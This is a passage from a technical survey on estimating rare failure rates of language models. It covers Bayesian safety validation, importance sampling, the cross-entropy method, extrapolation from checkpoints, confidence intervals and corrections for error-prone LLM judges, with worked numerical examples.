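*Bayesian safety validation* is an earlier staged method, developed for aviation. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used it to test a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A simulator produced the images from two inputs, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. After each round of tests, the method fits a logit-scale Gaussian process to all the results so far and chooses three new inputs:

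- one where the Gaussian process is most uncertain, with extra weight on inputs that are likely in operation,
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure,
- one drawn from the region where it predicts failure, in proportion to how likely each input is in operation.

After 999 tests, the method had found 571 failures, while random sampling from normal operation would have found about six. To estimate the failure probability in operation, the method predicts success or failure at every point on a fine grid of inputs and weights each prediction by how likely that input is to occur. The estimate was 0.58% and had settled after just over 400 tests. Nobody knows the true value for this system, so the result shows that the estimate was stable but not that it was correct.

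Moss and colleagues measured accuracy on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. With 90 tests, the average error was 3.6% of the true probability with all three rules, 4.4% with exploration alone, 22% with failure sampling alone and 94% with boundary refinement alone. Exploration therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, while the other two mainly increased the number of failures found.

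A fine grid is practical with two inputs and a fairly smooth boundary. Prompts have no such simple coordinates, so later work on language models describes them in other ways. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google DeepMind, uses a Gaussian process over benchmark questions. Its covariances come from other models' results on the same questions or, if there are none, from the similarity of the questions' text. To estimate the average error rate, the method repeatedly picks the question that most reduces the posterior variance of the average.

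The table shows the mean error of the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the budget covers 1% of each benchmark.

| Method | StrategyQA | MMLU law questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.011 | 0.006 |

On StrategyQA, most of the improvement came from the prior, while on the law questions most of it came from the choice of questions. The method often needed only one or two questions to get within one percentage point of the true error rate. With so few results, the estimate comes almost entirely from other models, so its accuracy depends on how closely they match the target. Pairing the target with a dissimilar model increased the error up to 100-fold. On new benchmarks, where only text similarity was available, the method beat random sampling on six out of nine.

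Huang and colleagues treat yes/no results as if they had normal noise, because this keeps the calculation exact. They also tried a Gaussian process designed for yes/no data, which relies on an approximate posterior. It often did worse, and its error on StrategyQA was 0.165. They say it needs more study.

This method is close to an optimal design for estimating a language model's failure rate, but it minimises the variance of the average instead of IMSE, and the errors on its benchmarks are common. A target precision of one percentage point is also too coarse for rare failures, since an estimate of zero would meet it for any model that fails less than 1% of the time. No published study appears to have applied an IMSE design to rare failures in a deployed language model.

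### When earlier results choose the probes

If a cell gets more probes because it has already produced failures, its observed failure rate will be too low on average. The extra probes correct pilot results that were too high, but results that were too low stay as they are. Suppose a cell fails 1% of the time, and the evaluator runs 100 pilot probes, then adds 900 more only if at least one fails. In 37% of runs, the pilot finds no failures and the estimate stays at zero. In the other runs, the pilot finds 1.6 failures on average, and the 900 new probes bring the estimate close to 1%. The average over all runs is 0.67%, a third too low.

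Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens under a wide class of rules that give more samples to options with higher averages. They work out the simplest case exactly. Two options succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, each gets one trial, and the third trial goes to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. The bias of the first option's average is

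−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

If both probabilities are 0.5, the average is too low by 0.0625. The bias disappears if the first option's outcome is certain, or if the second option never succeeds, because the third trial then always goes to the first.

The bias can also be positive, as *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows for cases where the data also determine when to stop or which result to report. If the evaluator in the example uses only the pilot data and reports only the cells where the pilot found a failure, the average estimate is 1.6% instead of 1%. Stopping at the first failure biases the estimate more. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate, which is one divided by the number of probes used, averages 4.7%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they drop treatments or end a trial early, and *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs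 II* (2022) notes that the usual estimate is sometimes called "naive" because it ignores such decisions.

Adaptive probing doesn't change the best-fitting rate in a likelihood fit, but that rate can still be too low on average over repeated runs of the procedure. A posterior based on a realistic prior avoids this problem. Its estimates stay above zero after a pilot with no failures, and they are right on average over cells whose rates follow the prior.

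Without a reliable prior, the simplest solution is to use the pilot only to set the allocation and to estimate the rates only from later probes. Nie and colleagues tested a similar approach with held-out data, along with a more complex correction that models the selection process. Discarding the pilot wastes probes, but the evaluator can keep it by averaging the two stages with weights fixed in advance. For example, each cell's estimate could be one quarter of its pilot rate plus three quarters of its second-stage rate. Both rates are unbiased, so the average is too. The pilot may determine how many second-stage probes a cell gets, but it must not change the weights. Every cell must get at least one second-stage probe, and preferably more, because very few probes would give a noisy estimate.

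The random reserve is a separate check because no result influences which inputs it contains. With 200 probes and a true overall rate of 0.00075, the standard error of its estimate is 0.0019, more than twice the rate itself. The reserve can expose a large mistake but is too small to detect a bias of a third.

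## Probing risky inputs more often and weighting the results back

An evaluator who sends extra probes to risky inputs sees a far higher share of failures than ordinary users do. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each failure, with lower weights for inputs that appear more often in the probes than in traffic.

### The weighted estimate

Suppose each probe goes to cell c with probability q_c, and the cell's share of traffic is w_c. A failure in that cell gets a weight of w_c/q_c, and a clean response counts as zero. The estimated overall failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of probes, N. If 6% of the probes go to cell D, which has 0.2% of the traffic, each failure there has a weight of 1/30.

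The average contribution of a single probe is

Σ q_c × (w_c/q_c) × p_c = Σ w_cp_c

This is the overall failure rate μ, whatever the q_c are, provided that every cell that can fail has some chance of a probe. The estimate is therefore unbiased. Its variance is

V = (1/N) × (Σ w_c²p_c/q_c − μ²)

A cell adds a lot to the variance if it supplies many failures in traffic but rarely gets a probe.

The evaluator can change the probabilities q_c after each batch, as long as each failure's weight is calculated from the probabilities used to choose its probe. Plain averages are too low when earlier results determine where the probes go, but the weighted estimate avoids this bias if the batch sizes are fixed in advance.

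### The best sampling distribution

The Lagrange argument behind Neyman allocation also gives the q_c that minimise V. They are proportional to

w_c√p_c

Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, prove the general version for simulations that can give different results for the same input. The best sampling density is proportional to the natural density of the inputs times the square root of the expected squared outcome at each input. A probe's yes/no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, equals its own square, so that factor is the square root of the input's failure rate.

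Neyman allocation uses w_c√(p_c(1 − p_c)), which is almost the same as w_c√p_c when failures are rare. In the four-cell example, importance sampling would put an average of 1,265, 356, 253 and 126 of the 2,000 probes in cells A to D, which is within 13 probes of Neyman allocation in every cell. Importance sampling has a 0.6% higher standard error because the number of probes in each cell is random. An evaluator who already has good cells therefore has no reason to prefer it. However, it also works without cells, because every prompt can have its own probability of selection.

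The rule also works well with poor guesses. If the evaluator thought that D failed 2% of the time instead of 20%, the standard error would be only 4% above the minimum.

Much of the literature instead makes q_c proportional to w_cp_c, without the square root. This is correct if each input either always fails or never does, because its failure rate is then 0 or 1, which equals its own square root. The ideal distribution then covers only the failing inputs, and the estimate has zero variance. But if responses within a cell vary, setting q_c = w_cp_c/μ gives a variance of exactly μ(1 − μ)/N, the same as plain random sampling. The evaluator collects many failures in D but leaves too few probes for A, where a single failure then has a weight of 7.5.

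*Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) gives the best rule for running each chosen input several times. The rule selects inputs with high failure rates more often, but runs each selected input more times if its failure rate is low. Multiplying how often an input is selected by how many times it is then run gives a total number of runs proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), which is Neyman allocation again.

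Since the failure rates are unknown, Chen and Choe use a pilot to fit a model of them, then draw the remaining inputs from the estimated best distribution. If the model has the right form, the best pilot size is proportional to n^(2/3), where n is the total number of runs. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a budget of 2,000 probes would call for a pilot of about 160. But in the four-cell example, 160 probes from ordinary traffic would have only an 11% chance of containing a failure.

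### Learning where a model fails

The *cross-entropy method* learns a sampling distribution from the failures it finds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to language models that almost always solve school-level maths problems. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000.

They wrote nine problem templates with placeholders for names, objects and numbers. Each template could produce about 100,000 equally likely problems. Failures were concentrated in a few placeholder values. For a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of these failures, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

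The method keeps a separate table of probabilities for each placeholder and updates the tables as follows:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all values.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the tables, run the model and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by its original probability divided by its current one.
4. For each placeholder, calculate the weighted share of failures with each value. Move the table one tenth of the way toward these shares. If the batch contains no failures, leave the tables unchanged.
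5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in all.
6. Mix the final distribution with the original one, so that 10%, 30% or 50% of problems come from the original.
7. Draw the remaining problems from this mixture and compute the weighted estimate, which can also include the problems from the earlier rounds.

Step 6 is important because a problem's probability is the product of its values' probabilities in the tables. After ten rounds, a value that never appeared in a failure still has 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its original probability. A problem with five such values has only 0.5% of its original probability, so a failure on it would have a weight of about 190. Drawing 10% of problems from the original distribution limits every weight to 10.

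Kim and colleagues tested three models and counted how many problems each sampling method needed for a confidence interval of a given width. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many problems as the cross-entropy method. This gain was unusually large. When 10% of the problems came from the original distribution, the median gain across 52 combinations of model, template and voting rule was about 2.8-fold, and the second largest was 17-fold.

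The voting rule explains much of the variation. A failure here means the majority answer among K responses was wrong. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the problems that the model consistently gets wrong, and importance sampling works best when failures come from such problems. For Gemini on the fruit problem, the gain was 1.1 with four votes, 2.8 with eight and 156 with sixteen. A user who gets a single response faces a different and usually higher failure rate, and Kim and colleagues expect smaller gains when estimating that rate. They also count a vote of sixteen responses as one inference.

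To check the estimates, they stored 16 to 40 responses to every problem and computed reference rates from a billion random draws of these responses. They then repeated each estimate on 100 independent samples and reported only the settings in which the 99% interval contained the reference value at least 98 times. This is good evidence that the weighting works. However, the reported gains are for the most efficient sample sizes, which an evaluator could not identify this way from a single run.

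The lowest failure rate they could estimate was 0.017%, well above one in 100,000. For combinations with no failures, they give only an upper bound of 0.00053%. The method also uses at least 5,000 probes before the final estimate, in ten rounds of at least 500 problems each. With 2,000 probes and a failure rate of 0.075%, most rounds would contain no failures and the tables would barely change.

### Turning a search into an estimate

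*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) gives ARC's definition of the target, the probability that an input from a known distribution triggers a given output. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling estimator if one can compute each input's probability under both the search and the original distribution. This is possible for templates and randomly generated text, but not for an expert's handwritten attack, because neither probability is known.

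Wu and Hilton drew each word piece of the input independently from a fixed list, such as pieces of Python code, and estimated how often a small model would rank a particular rare piece as the most likely to come next. They tested two forms of importance sampling. One uses the model's gradients to adjust the probabilities at each position separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs. They compared both with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate it. To get reference values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs.

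Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the advantage on the largest of the three models. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to outputs whose probabilities they already knew. A real evaluator would not know these probabilities.

They also describe a case in which any search would fail. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but one can easily estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. They therefore remain interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results.

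### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one particular prompt. The evaluator draws responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often and weights each failure by

probability under the deployed model / probability under the altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it complied with 74% at least once when given 10,000 random responses per request. The weighted estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

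The comparison leaves out requests that produced no failures in the 10,000 direct responses, so it doesn't test the lowest estimates. One of these estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting failures in any practical number of responses.

Angell and colleagues also estimated the failure probabilities of 25 rewordings of nearly every request. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. We can therefore learn little about a cell from an accurate estimate for one of its prompts. At about 1,000 responses per prompt, a budget of 2,000 queries would cover only two prompts.

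Long responses make the weights unstable, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the deployed model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the deployed model into the altered one at every token, or by switching to the deployed model partway through the response. Blending in 10% of the deployed model still allows a ratio of up to 10 at each token, so the weight is finite but has no useful cap.

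Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also applied importance sampling, but to much rarer outputs. They tested their method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in one group, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even including the work of building the altered model it samples from. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were still, on average, only within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead change one response step by step toward rarer outputs and then reweight the results. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this approach found no examples of events rarer than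 about one in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Reichherzer and colleagues developed ALE to estimate how rare a failure has become after fine-tuning. It uses two checkpoints (saved versions of the same model), taken either before and after fine-tuning or at two points during it. From the difference between them, ALE constructs a series of models indexed by α, where α = −1 is the fine-tuned model and α = 0 is the earlier one. Failures become more common as α increases.

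The logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line with α until failures become very common. ALE first finds a suitable setting, α*, near the upper end of this line. It does so by measuring how much the models' responses differ from those of the earlier checkpoint, which requires no judge. It then draws 1,024 responses at α* and has them judged. If a share P* of them fail, the estimated failure rate at a lower setting α is

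P* × exp((α − α*)s)

where s is the slope of the line. Normally, one would need failure rates at several settings to estimate the slope. ALE instead calculates how quickly the log-probability of each failing response rises with α, and averages this over the failures. This average is exactly the slope at α*.

In the token-comparison task, ALE chose a setting of 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 responses failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps from that setting, so small errors in the slope can greatly change the estimate. If the slope were 1.6, for example, a 10% error would change the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

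For 37 of 41 coding targets, ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. Each batch needed about 1,000 judged responses, but finding the setting took another 1,700 to 2,600 unjudged ones on average. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and fixed prompts. The theory also allows prompts drawn from a distribution, so one batch could in principle cover a whole cell.

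Reichherzer and colleagues also calculated importance-sampling estimates from the same batches, and from separate batches whose settings they chose with a judged pilot. The table shows five of their targets that required the model to write a whole function. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count. Coverage is the share of failing programs in the direct count that also appeared in ALE's batch.

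| Coverage | Direct failure rate | ALE extrapolation / direct | Importance sampling, same batch / direct | Importance sampling, judged pilot / direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation when the batch contained nearly all the kinds of failure that the target model produces. Otherwise, extrapolation was more accurate, although its estimate was still eight times too low at 12% coverage. The evaluator can't use coverage to choose between the two methods, because calculating it requires the direct count.

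### What access each method requires

| Method | What the evaluator samples differently | Access required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted cells | Prompts | Traffic shares, ordinary queries |
| Cross-entropy method (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts from templates | Known input probabilities, ordinary queries |
| Gradient-based search (Wu and Hilton) | Randomly generated inputs | Known input probabilities, model weights |
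| Altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Responses to a fixed prompt | Model weights |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Responses to a fixed prompt | All token probabilities from two checkpoints |

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read responses can use only the first two. The others suit developers and auditors with internal access, or anyone testing an open model.

### When the sampling distribution misses a failure

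Suppose that the evaluator in the four-cell example doesn't know about cell D and divides the probes among A, B and C in the best proportions for those three. The average estimate is then 0.00035, 53% below the true rate of 0.00075. With 2,000 probes, the standard error is 0.00030, slightly lower than the 0.00032 of the best design that includes D, and the interval is usually wide enough to include the true rate. A larger budget narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 100,000 probes, a typical 95% interval would run from 0.00027 to 0.00043, which excludes the true rate.

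A search that settled on cell C alone would produce a misleading interval even with 2,000 probes. The estimated overall rate would be 0.00018, with a typical interval from 0.00010 to 0.00026.

Giving D a tiny probability makes the estimate unbiased but hardly more useful. If one probe in 10,000 goes to D, a failure there has a weight of 20. About 96% of runs with 2,000 probes contain no failure in D, and their estimates are as low as before. In the other 4%, a single failure adds 0.01 to the estimate, 13 times the true overall rate.

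*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on testing safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, warns that this kind of underestimation can be "empirically hidden", because the results contain no sign of a region the method never sampled. The cross-entropy method is vulnerable because it learns only from failures it has already sampled. In Reichherzer and colleagues' test, the importance sampling estimate for the target with 0% coverage was 1.3% of the direct count, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%.

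*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) describes Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis's result that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs a sample size of roughly e^D. Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the sampling distribution from the distribution of real failures. For cells, D is the average of log(w_c/(μq_c)) over the failures that occur in traffic. In the example, e^D is 1,333 for plain random sampling and 127 for the best design. If one probe in 10,000 goes to cell D, e^D is about 3,800, which is worse than plain random sampling. If cell D gets no probes, e^D is infinite.

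### Mixing in ordinary traffic

The simplest protection is to draw some of the probes from ordinary traffic. Hesterberg (1995) showed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* that this limits the weights. If a share λ of the probes comes from traffic, q_c is at least λw_c, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The evaluator uses the same formula for all probes, with q_c calculated from the whole mixture.

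The table shows the effect for 2,000 probes in the four-cell example.

| Sampling distribution | Average estimate | Standard error | Runs with a failure from D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary traffic only | 0.00075 | 0.00061 | 55% |
| Best design | 0.00075 | 0.00032 | nearly 100% |
| Best design, 10% ordinary traffic | 0.00075 | 0.00032 | nearly 100% |
| Design without D | 0.00035 | 0.00030 | 0% |
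| Design without D, 10% ordinary traffic | 0.00075 | 0.00145 | 8% |
| Design without D, 50% ordinary traffic | 0.00075 | 0.00070 | 33% |

When the design is good, mixing in 10% ordinary traffic raises the standard error by only 0.2%. When the design omits D, the mixture removes the bias, but the estimate is less precise than one from plain random sampling. The evaluator is also unlikely to notice the omission, because in 92% of runs they still see no failure from D. In those runs, they would calculate a standard error of about 0.0003 from the results, a fifth of the true one.

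For a fixed prompt, drawing a fraction λ of the responses in full from the deployed model is equivalent to mixing in ordinary traffic. This caps each response's weight at 1/λ, regardless of its length.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how evenly the weights are spread. After scaling the weights so that they add up to one, it is

ESS = 1 / Σ (scaled weight)²

The effective sample size equals the number of observations if the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) also gives a stricter version, which is 1 divided by the largest scaled weight.

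A low ESS is a useful warning, especially when the evaluator calculates it only for the failures, since clean responses add nothing to the estimate. If the best design produces 25 failures in D, three in C and none in A or B, the ESS of these 28 failures is about 17. One more failure in A would lower it to 3.3, or 1.9 by the stricter version, because that failure has 45 times the weight of a failure in D. The evaluator would then know that more than half of the estimate came from one response, and could recheck the judge's label for that response and run more probes in A.

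But a high effective sample size (ESS) doesn't prove that the design is good, as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula relies on so many approximations that it is hard to regard the result as a reasonable estimate of the true ESS. The formula also doesn't account for where the samples lie. For all 2,000 probes, the ESS is higher with the design that omits D (about 1,610) than with the best design (about 1,520).

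### Comparing with direct counts

A direct count can reveal failures that the sampling distribution misses, but it needs too many probes when failures are rare enough to make importance sampling attractive. An evaluator with 2,000 probes can instead test the procedure on something that fails more often, such as a milder form of the same behaviour or an earlier version of the model. If the weighted estimate is far from the direct count, the evaluator shouldn't trust the procedure for rarer failures. A close match is weaker evidence that the procedure works for rarer failures, because they may take other forms.

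One successful comparison may also be luck, because a poor sampling distribution can give reasonable estimates in most runs and occasionally an enormous one. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat each estimate many times and report the 95th-percentile error.

Without a direct count, the evaluator can compare estimates that rely on different assumptions. For the target with 0% coverage, the two importance-sampling estimates were almost the same, and both were more than 60 times too low. They agreed because neither batch adequately represented the target's failures. ALE's extrapolation, which doesn't require the batch to contain the same failing programs, was about 100 times higher than the importance-sampling estimate from the same responses. A gap that large is a good reason to spend more of the budget on direct probes before reporting either figure.

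## Reporting the estimate and its uncertainty

Suppose the evaluator in the four-cell example has spent the 2,000 probes by Neyman allocation. A typical run produces no failures in 1,275 probes of cell A or 358 of B, three in 254 of C, and 23 in 113 of D. Weighting each cell's observed rate by its traffic share gives an estimated overall failure rate of 0.00062, a little below the true 0.00075. How far off the estimate could be is harder to determine, because cells A and B, which have 98% of the traffic, produced no failures.

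### Why normal intervals are too narrow

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It assumes that the estimate is approximately normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. In the typical run, the interval is 0.00034 to 0.00090, which includes the true rate. But if the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, only about 80% of the intervals would include it.

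The shortfall comes from cells A and B. A cell with no observed failures adds nothing to the standard error, as if the evaluator knew that its failure rate was zero. In 62% of runs, neither cell has an observed failure. The interval lies entirely below the true rate in a third of those runs, and this third accounts for practically all the misses.

Plain random sampling does no better. In the 22% of runs without a failure, the interval contains only zero. The method's *coverage*, the share of intervals that include the true value, is 78%.

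Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. The true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so few were close to zero, where the CLT approximation is worst. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also covered the true rate too rarely. Resampling can't help in a cell with no observed failures, because it never produces a failure that wasn't in the data.

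In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found low coverage on 142,404 real card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, nominal 95% intervals covered the true rate 92.1% of the time under uniform sampling. Coverage was between 63% and 82% for three methods that used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability of fraud below 1%, so these methods could easily miss them. Wu and colleagues suspect that runs without these cases underestimated both the fraud rate and its standard error.

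Guided sampling sometimes gives more reliable intervals than uniform sampling. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) simulated audits of seven collections of human-labelled online conversations. Interval coverage was below 90% in 47 test combinations for uniform sampling, 12 for a stratified Neyman design and 9 for active sampling.

### Intervals for a single cell

The *Clopper–Pearson* interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which 5% of runs would produce no more failures than the evaluator observed. When failures are rare, the bound for n probes is about 3.0/n after no failures (the rule of three), 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

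The *Wilson* interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. It contains every rate p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures.

With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior after K failures in n queries is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + K and 1 + n − K, and its 95th percentile is the upper bound. For a cell with no failures, this bound is almost identical to the Clopper–Pearson bound, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/n, which is about a third lower.

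Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. For a safety bound, an interval that is too wide is easier to defend than one that is too narrow.

All these formulas assume that the probes are independent and that their number doesn't depend on the results. Independence fails if many of the prompts are variants of a few templates. When Bowyer and colleagues tested this case, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. An evaluator who checks the results after each batch and stops when the interval is narrow enough needs an interval that remains valid at every check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops one for model judges with human audits.

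### Combining the cells

The overall failure rate is a weighted sum of the cells' rates, and no standard formula gives its exact interval. The Bayesian method is the easiest. The evaluator draws a rate from each cell's posterior, multiplies it by that cell's share of traffic, adds the results, and repeats this thousands of times to get an interval. To combine exact bounds instead, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the cells, calculate a stricter bound for each, and add the bounds using the same weights.

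The table applies these methods to the typical run. All the bounds are one-sided.

| Method | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| Jeffreys prior in each cell | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| Flat prior in each cell | 0.0016 | 0.0031 |
| Exact bounds, A and B combined | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| Exact bounds, every cell separate | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

Bounding clean cells separately is more conservative than necessary, because A and B are unlikely both to have high failure rates and still produce no failures. The evaluator can instead find the largest contribution to the overall rate from any combination of failure rates that would leave both cells clean at least 5% of the time. The worst case puts all the risk in one cell, so the joint bound for any group of clean cells is about three times the largest value of w_c/n_c, a cell's traffic share divided by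 its number of probes.

This matters even more with many cells. Suppose 100 cells with equal traffic each get 20 probes, and all 2,000 responses are clean. The joint bound on the overall rate is 0.15%, the same as for 2,000 random probes. A separate flat prior in every cell would give a point estimate of 4.5%, because each prior adds an imaginary failure, for a total of 100. An evaluator with many cells should use the joint bound, or a prior that lets the cells share information.

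### The large quiet cell

Cell A contributes 3 × 0.9/1,275, or 0.0021, to the upper bound, almost three times the true overall rate. Each probe in A represents 0.07% of all traffic, 40 times as much as a probe in D. Neyman allocation increases A's contribution because it moves probes from A to cells where outcomes vary more. It minimises the expected error of the estimate, not the upper bound when no failures are found. Even putting all 2,000 probes in A would only reduce its contribution to 0.00135.

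Only outside information can tighten the bound much further, and the best kind is more data of the same sort. If the evaluator also has 10,000 judged conversations from A with the same model and no failures, A's contribution falls to 0.00024. Data from an earlier model deserve less weight. Counting 10,000 of its failure-free conversations as 1,000 probes would make the contribution 0.0012, but the discount is a judgment, so the report should show the result for more than one discount.

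Plausible assumptions about the order of the cells' failure rates tighten the bound only modestly. If the evaluator assumes that everyday questions cause failures no more often than the inputs in B, the joint bound for the two cells falls only from 0.0021 to 0.0018, because B has few probes. Bowyer and colleagues warn that an informative prior gives narrower intervals with the right coverage only if it matches the true distribution of rates, which is rarely known. The report should therefore include the bound without the prior, for readers who distrust it.

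Cells with no probes are the extreme case. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes confidence intervals from *identification bounds*, which describe what the observed labels alone establish. If cells A and B get no probes, as happened under the zero-allocation rule with a strong prior, their contribution could be anything from 0 to 0.98 based on the labels, and any narrower range comes from the prior.

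### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge flags 90% of real failures (its *recall*, r) and 1% of safe responses (its *false-positive rate*, f). If the true failure rate is θ, the share of responses it flags is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

For θ = 0.00075, this is 1.07%, which is 14 times the true rate, and 94% of the flags are false. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

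estimated θ = (p − f)/(r − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of judged probes, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and failing responses that people labelled to measure f and r.

The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate is far too noisy for rare failures. With 2,000 random probes, the standard error is 0.0026, more than three times the failure rate, even if the evaluator knows f and r exactly. Over a third of runs would give a negative estimate. Measuring f on 500 safe responses would add an error of 0.0050. Reducing that error to 0.0003 would take about 139,000 human labels.

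Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes checking r − f before trusting a corrected estimate, because a small value magnifies every error. In one of his tests, on biology questions, r − f was 0.09, which multiplies errors by about 11. The judge in the example has an r − f of 0.89, so it would pass easily. For rare failures, the evaluator also has to compare f with the failure rate.

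*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge without estimating r and f separately. It takes the judge's flag rate on all the responses and subtracts the average difference between the judge's and people's labels on a random subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But in this example, with 500 human labels and unlimited judge labels, their formulas give standard errors of 0.0050 for Rogan–Gladen and 0.0045 for PPI, both larger than the 0.0012 from the human labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, reduces the judge's influence when its labels aren't informative, so it does slightly better than the human labels alone.

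The potential saving depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The table applies this rule to judges with 90% recall when the true failure rate is 0.075%.

| False-positive rate | Responses flagged | Flags that are false | Human labels saved |
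| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.07% | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 13% | 78% |

Lee and colleagues compare their correction with human labelling for failure rates of any size. Under their condition, the judge with 90% recall and 1% false positives would be worth using only if the true failure rate is above about 1.4%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two responses, was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone.

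Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, fit the failure rate and the judge's error rates together and restrict the error rates to a plausible range. This reduces noise but adds some bias. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than for methods without cells, and up to about 30% lower when they also modelled groups of responses separately. These gains are useful but much too small to make an estimate reliable when 94% of flags are false.

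### Dividing the budget between probes and people

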